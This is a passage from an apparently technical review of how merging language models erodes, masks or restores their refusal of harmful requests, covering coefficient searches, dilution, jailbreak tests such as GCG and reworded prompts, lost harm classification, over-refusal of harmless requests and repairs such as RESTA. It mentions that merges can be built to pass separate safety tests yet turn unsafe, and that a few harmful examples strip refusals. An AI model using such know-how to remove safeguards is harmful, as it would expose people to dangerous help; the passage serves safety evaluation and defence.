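Another of Hammoud and colleagues' results is harder to explain by inheritance. They merged three models with safety scores of 91.6 (Mistral), 80.0 (WizardMath) and 65.0 (MAmmoTH2), using an automatic search to choose the coefficients. The search scored each merged model on how well it predicted the specialists' answers to questions in their fields, and ignored safety. The TIES merge had a safety score of 49.1, and adding DARE gave 48.3. The TIES merge gave about 275 more unsafe responses than MAmmoTH2, the least safe parent, which is far too many to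 be chance. Two merges of only Mistral and MAmmoTH2, also made with such a search, scored 61.6 and 60.6. Both scores are below those of the parents, but chance or the judge's errors could explain gaps that small.

Searching for merging coefficients on skill data can reduce safety, partly because the specialist models generate the answers in that data. A specialist gives high probability to its own answers, so the search tends to favor coefficients that bring the merged model closer to the specialists, which were the less safe parents in these experiments.

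Merge settings that give nearly equal skill can differ greatly in safety, and the search for settings ignores this difference. For Llama and OpenBioLLM, one search used questions that OpenBioLLM had generated, and another used real questions from medical and biology tests. The first produced a model with 73.2% accuracy and a safety score of 79.8, and the second produced one with 73.8% accuracy and a safety score of 89.7.

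The search didn't even improve skill. On ARC, a science test, the three-parent TIES merge from the search scored 56.2%, compared with 59.2% for the best manually chosen settings. That comparison favors the manual settings, because Hammoud and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on ARC itself. But MAmmoTH2 alone also scored higher than the merge from the search, at 57.2%.

The merged model gave unsafe responses to 50.9% of the prompts, compared with 8.4%, 20.0% and 35.0% for its three parents. It could have inherited all of these failures. If the parents had all failed on different prompts, at least one of them would have failed on 63.4%. But models probably fail on many of the same prompts, so the merged model likely failed on some that every parent answered safely. Either way, it lost a large share of its safest parent's refusals.

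Subtraction could be part of the cause. If WizardMath also started from the pretrained model, task arithmetic with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ for the two specialists multiplies the chat model's update by 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. When both coefficients are 0.7, this factor is −0.4, so the merge subtracts some of the training that taught the model to refuse. Song and Zheng warn that subtracting a safety task vector can produce a model without safety training. It is unclear whether this happened here, because Hammoud and colleagues don't report the coefficients, and TIES averages the task vectors instead of adding them. However, this explanation would fit their result with LM-Cocktail, whose coefficients are never negative and always sum to 1. Its three-parent merge scored 62.3, only slightly below MAmmoTH2.

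Such results can also occur outside the laboratory. Hammoud and colleagues tested a public merge of seven models, made with DARE, that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. The merged model scored 53.0 on safety, while its parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0, with three above 90. It also wasn't consistently better than its parents at anything else, so general damage from the merge may have contributed to its low safety score.

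These were accidents, but *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately build models that pass safety tests separately but become unsafe once merged. Testing the models separately therefore can't replace testing the merged model.

### Adding refusals to the coefficient search

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat refusal as one more skill that the search should preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, all the parents answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The search then uses 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals and 1,000 skill questions paired with the specialists' answers. It looks for the coefficients that minimize

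L_refusal + αL_skill

where each L is the merged model's prediction error on one set of examples, and α is 0.3. A search takes about 45 minutes on four graphics processors. LM-Cocktail can use the same examples, but it does no search and sets each parent's coefficient according to how well that parent predicts the answers.

The table compares safety scores for manually chosen settings, skill data alone, and skill data with refusals.

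| Parents and method | Manual settings | Skill data | Skill and refusal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2, TIES | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2, SLERP | 75.1 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2, LM-Cocktail | – | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, TIES | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Llama and OpenBioLLM, LM-Cocktail | – | 92.6 | 94.1 |
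| Three parents, TIES | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| Three parents, DARE with TIES | 72.8 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| Three parents, LM-Cocktail | – | 62.3 | 65.3 |

Refusal data improved safety in every case. The best Llama merges came within 2 points of the original chat model, but the Mistral merges remained at least 13 points below theirs. Some of the improvement only reversed the safety loss from the search on skill data. For the three-parent TIES merge, refusal data raised the score from 49.1 to 76.6, but the merge had already scored 76.5 with manual settings.

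The remedy caused little loss of skill, though these experiments couldn't have shown a large loss because OpenBioLLM was only 2.9 points more accurate than Llama in its own field. The loss could be much larger for a specialist that had learned a great deal the chat model didn't know. When Hammoud and colleagues doubled the length of the search, safety rose from 96.0 to 97.3 while accuracy fell from 73.6% to 72.2%, which hints at a trade-off.

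Small differences in the table probably mean little. The safety scores were 95.6, 93.0 and 96.0 with 200, 500 and 1,000 examples of each kind, which suggests that scores can vary by a few points by chance.

The test also favors the remedy in two ways. Llama Guard 2 both selects the refusals and grades the final model, so the search may partly be optimizing for what this classifier accepts. Hammoud and colleagues also didn't check whether the merged models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and the skill tests might not reveal the problem because they are multiple choice.

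The remedy requires at least one safe parent. If every parent complies with a harmful question, the method has no refusal to collect and discards the question. Refusals from another source wouldn't help, because changing the coefficients can only strengthen or weaken what the parents have already learned. A company merging copies of its own chat model can usually supply a safe parent, since it still has the original.

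### Merging a chat model back toward its pretrained version

Merging a chat model with its own pretrained version isolates the effect of dilution, because no other specialist is involved. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, made such merges to correct overconfidence. On difficult science questions, post-training raised the average confidence of Gemma 3 models from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. Merging reversed some of this increase, and the merged models were often more accurate than either parent. These benefits give people a good reason to make such merges, so the effect on safety matters in practice.

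The table shows results for the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. λ is the chat model's share of the merge. ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful statements about minorities, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer.

| λ | ToxiGen | WMDP | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
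| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

Dilution reduced the safety gain from post-training far more than the gain in instruction following. When the post-training update was scaled down by a tenth (λ = 0.9), the merged model kept 98% of the chat model's gain in instruction following but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen. At the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B lost its whole gain on ToxiGen, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3.

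However, ToxiGen may be a poor measure of refusal. According to *Eureka* (2024), testers can either ask a model to judge whether a statement is toxic or see how it continues one. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier say their test measures toxic generation, but other papers, including *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), use ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test of recognizing hateful content. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier may have used it this way too, because Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to every question. If so, the merged models mainly lost the ability to recognize hateful statements, or to answer questions about them in the required form.

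The WMDP scores stayed nearly flat, between 56 and 59 for Gemma and between 58 and 63 for Qwen. This isn't very reassuring, because the test measures what a model knows, not whether it will share that knowledge. Both parents already had the knowledge, so merging was unlikely to change the score. If dilution weakens refusal, the same knowledge becomes easier to obtain.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusal more directly. They tested models at small steps between the pretrained Llama 2 and its chat model, giving each one 80 harmful requests and using key phrases to detect refusals. Models near the chat model refused as often as the chat model did. A little dilution may therefore leave refusal intact, even if it makes ToxiGen scores much worse.

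Peng and colleagues also moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests after small moves, but refusal collapsed abruptly after larger ones, while performance on ordinary knowledge questions declined gradually. They call the safe region around a chat model its safety basin. Outside it, the models still wrote fluent answers, so a quick check of a merged model's writing wouldn't reveal the problem. A merge is usually one large update, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes is riskier than many small ones.

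Basins measured in random directions may be a poor guide to merging, because merging moves a model in a specific direction, toward another model. *AsFT* (2025) found that models stay safe over much larger moves along the line between an aligned model and its unaligned version than in a direction learned from harmful data. This suggests that merging with an actively harmful model is more dangerous than moving a chat model the same distance toward its unaligned version. It may also explain why the uncensored models in Ma and colleagues' tests had a clear effect long before the coefficient reached 1. The gradual rise they found is consistent with basins that have sharp edges, since different requests could reach their edges at different coefficients.

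### Whether the pretrained model sets a safety floor

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that merging a chat model with its pretrained version creates no new risk, because the pretrained model is already public and any merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They call the pretrained model the safety floor.

The paper's own results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 compared with 60.3, and most scored higher on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and may be noise, but there is also no theoretical reason a merged model must be at least as safe as its less safe parent, since a network's behavior isn't linear in its weights. The paper's main finding is that merged models are often more accurate than both parents, and they could also be less safe than both.

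A more serious problem is that harm depends on ability as well as willingness. A pretrained model rarely refuses, but it also follows instructions badly, so it is less useful to someone seeking help with something harmful. At λ = 0.9, the Gemma merge followed instructions almost as well as the chat model. If its tendency to refuse had fallen as much as its ToxiGen score, it could be more dangerous than either parent. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier didn't directly test for this combination of weaker refusal and strong instruction following.

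The argument is stronger for people who want an unsafe model and have the weights, because they have easier options than merging. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on ten harmful examples, and it then complied with 85% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. Publishing another weakly protected merge adds little to what such people can already do.

For a company that plans to replace its chat model with a merged one, the right safety baseline is the chat model, not the pretrained model. Its customers were using the chat model, so any refusals the merged model has lost are a new risk to them, however unsafe the pretrained model may be. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier themselves advise thorough safety testing before deploying such a merge.

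## What happens to safety when every specialist is harmless

A specialist that has learned nothing harmful can still make a merged model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Whether this happens depends on the base model and on what the specialist learned. A low attack success rate after such a merge can be misleading, because some chat models refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply when it is reworded, and merging does not fix this weakness. A merged model may also keep refusing but lose the ability to rate how harmful a request is.

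### Adding a mathematics specialist to a chat model

The uncensored models that Ma and colleagues merged into chat models made up half of their experiment, SkillSafe-Bench, and the other half used specialists in a harmless skill, mathematics. For each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), they trained a LoRA adapter on MetaMathQA, a public collection of mathematics questions with worked answers, and added it into the weights to get a mathematics specialist. They then merged each chat model separately with its mathematics specialist and its uncensored one, using four methods and five merge coefficients, for a total of 120 merged models. Each merged model answered the same 400 harmful requests once.

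The table shows the static attack success rates for task arithmetic.

| Base model and specialist | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama, uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
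| Mistral, mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |

On Qwen and Llama, the mathematics specialist didn't raise the rate with any method or coefficient. On Mistral, it raised the rate every time, to between 50.0% and 66.5%. At a coefficient of 1, the mathematics specialist did as much damage to Mistral as deliberately removing its refusals did.

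Every merge contained only one specialist, so interference can't explain this damage. At a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic returns the specialist itself, so Mistral lost refusals during fine-tuning, before any merge. Applying one fifth of the mathematics update caused 19% of the total increase, but applying two fifths caused 81%. A merge would therefore have to scale this update down a long way to protect refusal, and would probably lose much of the new skill.

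Using a single specialist also helps explain why the four methods never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points at the same setting. Ma and colleagues conclude that the effect on safety comes from the task vector and not from the method. But with one task vector, TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, and a weighted average of the two models is the same formula as task arithmetic:

(1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_specialist = θ_base + λτ

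The measured rates for these two identical methods still differed by up to 2.6 points, presumably because of rounding or chance, so a spread of 3.5 points is barely larger than the noise. The methods might differ much more in a merge of several specialists.

Ma and colleagues attribute Mistral's losses to weak safety training. The model complied with nearly half the requests before merging, and its developer released it without any moderation mechanisms. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on one weakly trained model, which differs from the others in many ways. One of their own results also suggests that starting out safe is not enough to prevent losses. They merged mathematics specialists into three more chat models at a coefficient of 0.6. Qwen2.5-14B had started out safer than either Llama or the smaller Qwen, but its attack success rate rose from 8% to 14%, which is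 unlikely to be chance with 400 requests. The rate for Phi-4-mini rose from 12% to 14%, which could easily be chance, and the rate for Gemma-2-9B stayed at 2%.

### An apparent gain in safety

Ma and colleagues found that mathematics roughly halved the attack success rate on Qwen and Llama, but that this apparent gain in safety was largely an artifact of their scoring. Their requests come from HarmBench, a public collection that includes requests for copyrighted text. Under HarmBench's rule, such a request succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text almost word for word, but Ma and colleagues applied their usual two classifiers to every response. In a random sample of 50 requests, 13 of which concerned copyright, the classifiers flagged 21% of the copyright responses, while HarmBench's check flagged none.

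The models had apparently tried to recite a text and got it wrong. A merged model that makes fewer such attempts scores better without becoming more likely to refuse a dangerous request. The same artifact could hide a small rise in real compliance. The results therefore show no visible harm from mathematics on these two models, but they do not rule it out.

Other researchers have found that training on mathematics does reduce safety, even for the same Llama model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher attack success rates for Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics, on code and on classifying the sentiment of sentences.

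The choice of harmful requests may explain part of the disagreement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K mathematics problems and used the same judge for several sets of requests. The fine-tuned model gave harmful responses much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of BeaverTails requests with clearly harmful intent.

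A fine-tuned model's safety also depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning runs with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. After four passes over one harmless dataset, a small Llama model fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A difference of a few percentage points between two merged models could therefore come from the seeds used to train their specialists.

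The effect also depends on what a harmless specialist learned. Ma and colleagues tested two more specialists on Qwen2.5-7B, whose original rate was about 20%. A coding specialist gave 24%, a difference that could be due to chance, but a specialist trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, gave 28%. Every Alpaca example shows the model following a user's request in ordinary language, and the requests cover all kinds of subjects. This training may carry over to harmful requests more easily than training on worked mathematics does.

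The source of the answers also seems to matter. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and a similar dataset, then trained it on those answers. This weakened refusal much less than training on the datasets' original answers did, which fits the earlier finding that models change less when they learn from their own outputs. Deployed copies that learn from answers written by a customer's staff are probably at higher risk of losing refusal, even if every answer is harmless.

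None of these experiments shows what happens to refusal when someone merges many harmless specialists. Averaging would dilute any damage specific to one of them. But if different kinds of harmless training weaken refusal through similar weight changes, averaging would preserve what those changes have in common.

### Similar static scores, different robustness

The mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B are much less safe under attack than those of Llama-3.1-8B, although their static rates at a coefficient of 0.6 are similar (10.0% and 7.7%). Ma and colleagues ran GCG, which they had also used on the unmerged models, on the sample of 50 requests. Across three coefficients, the attack raised the rates for Qwen's merges from 10–24% to 28–38%, and those for Llama's from 4–8% to 6–12%. When the attack ran five times as long, Qwen's rate reached 40%, while Llama's was still 12%.

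This difference between static and adaptive results is called the static–adaptive gap. For Qwen's mathematics merges, it averaged 17 points in a pooled analysis (95% confidence interval 9 to 25). Including copyright requests understated the gap, which was 25 points without them. For Mistral's merges, which already complied with most requests, the attack barely increased compliance.

Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to report a general gap only if it averaged more than 15 points, with a confidence interval that excluded 10. The gap was large for some base models and close to zero for others, so they drew the narrower conclusion that static safety doesn't predict robustness. Their data support this conclusion. Qwen was also more vulnerable than Llama to two attacks of other kinds, although one of them was weak and reached only 16% on Qwen and 8% on Llama.

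### Fragility that was already in the base model

Unmerged Qwen2.5-7B complied with 48% of requests under the GCG attack, more than any of its mathematics merges, so a high compliance rate under attack doesn't show that merging caused it.

Ma and colleagues made the same comparison on more models with a simpler test, which gives the model each request in six fixed wordings and keeps the response that seems least like a refusal. This test is only partly adaptive, since every model gets the same wordings. The table compares its results on 50 requests with those of the plain static test on 400. All merges use a coefficient of 0.6.

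| Base model | Test | Unmerged | With mathematics | With uncensored model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| | Six wordings | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| | Six wordings | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plain | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| | Six wordings | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | Plain | 12% | 14% | 42% |
| | Six wordings | 16% | 14% | 72% |

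Gemma was the safest model on the plain test, but in the six-wording test it complied with 64% of requests before any merge and 60% after the mathematics merge, a difference of two requests out of 50. Its fragility predated the merge, but someone who tested only the merged model could easily have blamed the merge.

For Gemma and the smaller Qwen, even the uncensored merges did no worse than the original models in the six-wording test. Refusal in the original models was already so easy to get around that removing it made no measurable difference. Phi-4-mini's refusal was harder to get around. Adding mathematics left its score about the same, but adding the uncensored model raised it from 16% to 72%. A test under attack can therefore detect damage from a merge only if the base model was fairly robust.

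Qwen2.5-14B is the main exception to the pattern of inherited fragility. Adding mathematics raised its six-wording rate from 54% to 70%, or eight more requests out of 50, and its plain rate rose as well. The merge itself probably did some damage, but the evidence is mixed because the rate under GCG fell from 20% to 10%.

The GCG attack was a poor way to compare model families. It got Gemma to comply with none of the 50 requests before the merge and 4% after it, although other wordings worked on more than half. On Phi-4-mini, GCG succeeded more often than the six wordings did. A low score under one attack may only mean that the attack is poorly suited to the model.

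Testers may be able to find this fragility without an elaborate attack. When Ma and colleagues scored the six wordings separately on Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics merge, one succeeded on 74% of requests, while the plain wording succeeded on 14%. Much of the gap between static and adaptive tests therefore comes from the choice of fixed wording, and a static test with more varied wordings would have revealed the fragility with little extra work.

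### Refusal survives but classification doesn't

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. Pushing a model's internal state in a direction linked to harmfulness made the model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it in a direction linked to refusal tended to make the model refuse without changing its judgment of the request.

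Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested whether a merged model could keep the skills of two fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned every weight in two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a chat model with about 1 billion weights. One copy learned to refuse harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of about 262,000 examples that includes many disguised requests as well as harmless ones. The other learned to grade medical requests by harm, using about 9,000 examples.

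The medical requests came from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, who define four levels of harm:

- Level 0 is harmless, such as asking how hospitals can allocate intensive-care beds fairly.
- Level 1 is ethically inappropriate, such as asking how to exaggerate symptoms to get admitted sooner.
- Level 2 is legally questionable, such as a doctor asking how to sell a patient surgery off the books.
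- Level 3 is dangerous to the health system or society, such as an administrator asking how to overbill insurers systematically.

Choudhary and colleagues merged the two specialists with equal weights, using four methods.

| Model | Correct harm level | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classification specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
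| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept 88% to 95% of the refusal specialist's gain over the original model, but at most 16% of the classification specialist's gain. They also refused too often, declining 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with about 7% for the original model. DARE with TIES answered the fewest harmless requests and almost never gave the correct harm level, yet it would look like the best merge if refusal of harmful requests were the only measure.

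Some of these scores can be misleading. Random guessing among four harm levels would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores below 1% is probably not giving a level at all. It may be answering or refusing the request instead. The classification specialist refused only 0.8% of harmful requests, but it had learned to reply with a harm level, which is neither a refusal nor help with the request.

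The experiment therefore shows that the merged models stopped reporting the harm level correctly, but not that they lost all internal representation of how harmful a request is. A tester could check this by restricting the merged model's answer to the four levels and seeing which one it assigns the highest probability. If accuracy recovered, the merge would mostly have damaged the model's ability to answer in the required format.

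### Does the size of the updates explain the loss?

Choudhary and colleagues blame the difference in size between the two updates. The refusal specialist's task vector was 4 to 5 times as long as the other in every layer (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35). The two vectors' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.011, so the updates didn't oppose each other overall. But where their signs conflicted, the merge kept the refusal specialist's sign 73.5% of the time, because its changes were usually larger.

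This explanation fits TIES best, because its sign vote favors larger changes. Choudhary and colleagues write that trimming also favors the larger update, but TIES trims each task vector separately, so a small vector keeps the same share of its entries as a large one. SLERP offers no separate evidence, because it is almost the same as plain averaging for complete models.

Experiments on image models support the idea that unequal task vector lengths harm merging. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, merged eight CLIP specialists after training one of them with ten times the usual learning rate, which made its task vector 5 to 7 times as long. Every merging method did worse. For the smaller of two CLIP models, average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. When they shrank the long vector and briefly retrained that specialist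 to match its earlier predictions, accuracy recovered to 70.0% with task arithmetic and 73.1% with TIES.

Yoshida and colleagues also offer a geometric argument. If two task vectors are perpendicular and the shorter one is δ times as long as the longer one, the cosines between their sum and each vector are

1/√(1 + δ²) for the longer vector, and δ/√(1 + δ²) for the shorter one.

If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the classification vector, their cosines with the merged update are about 0.98 and 0.22, so the update points almost entirely in the refusal direction. Yoshida and colleagues infer that the merged model behaves like the specialist with the longer vector and loses what the other learned.

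The geometry is correct, but it doesn't support the inference. The sum still contains all of the shorter vector. If outputs responded linearly to weight changes, the shorter vector would have the same effect on its own task as before, and any damage to that task would come from the longer vector. By the curvature formula for interference, a vector 4 to 5 times as long does 16 to 25 times as much damage at equal curvature. This is a better reason to expect worse performance on the shorter vector's task, but it depends on a curvature that nobody measured here.

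Dilution is another possible cause. The plain average halves both updates, and half of the classification update might not be enough to make the model reply with a harm level, even without the refusal update. Refusal could persist more easily after the same halving because its update was much larger and the original model already refused 28.7% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test half the classification update on its own, a control that would separate dilution from interference.

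### The rerun with equal amounts of data

The refusal specialist was trained on about 29 times as many examples as the classification specialist, which could explain its larger update. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a new refusal specialist on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of weight changes above 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. This share counts only the largest changes, so the length of the task vector may have shrunk much less.

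| Model | Correct harm level | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New refusal specialist | 0.4% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Plain average | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% | 92.4% |

Shrinking the refusal update didn't improve classification with three of the four methods, which suggests that the update's size wasn't the main cause of the loss. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. This is consistent with most of the loss coming from halving the classification update, since the rerun halved it too. Interference from a smaller but still substantial refusal update could also explain the result.

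Choudhary and colleagues see support for their explanation in DARE with TIES, where classification accuracy rose to 20.0% and refusal fell to 29.2%. This shows that the balance between the two skills can shift, but the merged model kept neither well. Its accuracy was still below chance, and it refused harmful requests about as often as the original chat model, so it had lost nearly everything the refusal specialist learned. Deleting a different random set of entries might give a different result.

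The new refusal specialist was also worse at refusing before any merge, at 77.0% compared with 88.0% for the original. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the rerun therefore changed both the size of the update and the strength of the skill. A cleaner test, which they leave to future work, would rescale the original task vectors to the same length before merging them. Even that wouldn't fully separate the causes, because rescaling a task vector also changes how well its specialist performs. Testing each rescaled specialist alone before merging would help.

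Choudhary and colleagues also searched the models' 104 attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens, for the smallest set necessary for each model's task. The survival of particular heads is evidently a poor guide to which skill survives. After plain averaging, 82% of the heads necessary only for refusal were still necessary, compared with 43% of those necessary only for classification, which seems to match the loss of classification. With DARE and TIES, the figures were 29% for refusal and 60% for classification, yet the merged model still refused well and classified almost nothing correctly. In the rerun, plain averaging kept more of the classification heads, but classification didn't recover.

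### Which comparisons a tester needs

Three problems can look alike in tests of the merged model alone, though they need different remedies: the merge may have weakened refusal, the base model may already have been fragile, or the merged model may refuse well but have lost its judgment. Running the same tests on the base model usually distinguishes them.

| Problem | Plain harmful requests | Requests under attack | Harmless requests and harm grading |
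| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eroded refusal | More compliance than the base model | More compliance, if the base model was robust | May not change |
| Fragile base model | Few successes in either model | Many successes in both models | May not change |
| Lost judgment | May look safe | May look safe | More needless refusals or worse grading than the models that went into the merge |

If the merged model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests, the next step is to test each specialist alone. A specialist that already complies with too many of them lost its refusals in fine-tuning, as Mistral's mathematics specialist did, so changing the merging method may not help much. If every specialist refuses well and the merged model doesn't, the merge caused the loss.

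Eroded refusal may be fairly easy to repair, because the model can still recognize a harmful request. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. They then examined which opening words each layer of a fine-tuned model favored. The tendency to refuse still grew through the middle and late layers, but the tendency to comply had become stronger. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights, and a few safety examples restored refusal. This is roughly the reverse of the Gemma-3-1B result, where the merged models refused but no longer reported how harmful a request was.

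A fragile base model needs better safety training or a replacement, since changing the merge coefficients is unlikely to add robustness that neither the base model nor the specialists have. Loss of the ability to judge risk matters most when the merged model has to do more than refuse, such as sorting messages by risk for a hospital. A refusal score doesn't measure that ability, so testers have to measure directly how well the model grades risk, and also count how often it refuses harmless requests.

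A merged model can also fail a safety test because its answers no longer make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these answers unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The team recommends reporting perplexity alongside safety scores to catch such cases. Reading a few dozen responses would also reveal the problem.

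Small samples limit all of these comparisons. With 50 requests and a true rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a tester could easily miss moderate damage. Testers can learn more from a small sample by giving both models the same requests and counting how many answers change from refusal to compliance, and how many change the other way, instead of comparing two separate percentages.

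## Merging methods designed to keep refusal

Several merging methods try to give a model a new skill without weakening refusal, or to restore refusal after fine-tuning has weakened it. They assume, to different degrees, that refusal occupies an identifiable part of the weights, which a merge can restore or protect without changing the skill. Methods that add refusal back depend less on this assumption and have mostly worked in tests. Methods that have to find the right weights or directions have done less well, and one of them failed to repair a merge with a clearly unsafe specialist model.

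### Does refusal have a location?

To support the assumption, Ma and colleagues cite earlier findings that the weights responsible for safety are few and mostly separate from those for ordinary skills, and that refusal depends on roughly a single direction in a running model's internal state. In their own experiment, they compared a chat model with a public copy that no longer refuses to estimate a "safety subspace", a small set of directions in each layer. Suppressing the strongest direction in Qwen2.5-7B raised its attack success rate from 20% to 64%, while its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one point each.

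Other researchers have found that safety and ordinary skills are hard to separate. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that directions that strongly affect safety also strongly affect usefulness, and that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions of a model. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that built SkillSafe-Bench) compared the 20% of weights most important for safety with the 20% most important for mathematics or coding in models based on Llama-3-8B. The two sets overlapped substantially in most layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some weights matter for writing any sensible sentence and would be in every such set.

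These findings are compatible. The Qwen experiment shows that refusal depends on one direction, but refusal may also depend on other things. Strengthening refusal along a known direction may therefore help however the refusal was lost, but protecting only that direction will miss damage elsewhere.

### RESTA: adding a safety vector back

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". They treat the harm from fine-tuning as a step backward along a safety vector δ:

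θ_specialist = θ_ideal − cδ

Here θ_ideal has the new skill and intact refusal, and c is the unknown size of the step. RESTA adds the vector back with a coefficient γ:

θ_repaired = θ_specialist + γδ = θ_ideal − (c − γ)δ

The repair is exact if γ equals c. Since c is unknown, Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

Bhardwaj and colleagues computed δ by subtracting the weights of a deliberately unsafe copy of the chat model from the chat model's own weights. They had trained the copy on 100 harmful questions with answers. If the pretrained model's weights were subtracted instead, δ would also contain everything else the chat model learned, such as how to follow instructions.

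RESTA was tested on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model after fine-tuning on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and mathematics. GPT-4 judged the responses to 550 harmful questions. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses.

| Model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 33.6% | 22.2% |
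| With RESTA | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| With RESTA and DARE | 12.2% | 4.3% |

The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, which favors the method. But RESTA also worked on three other sets of harmful questions, where combining it with DARE cut the average rate for the LoRA models from 18.6% to 5.1%. It was less effective in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions, the rate for LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still far above the original chat model's 10.2%.

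The loss of skill was small. By a rough calculation from the published scores, RESTA without DARE kept an average of about 80% of the fine-tuning gains for the LoRA models and 99% for the fully fine-tuned ones. These percentages are imprecise because some of the original gains were only a few points.

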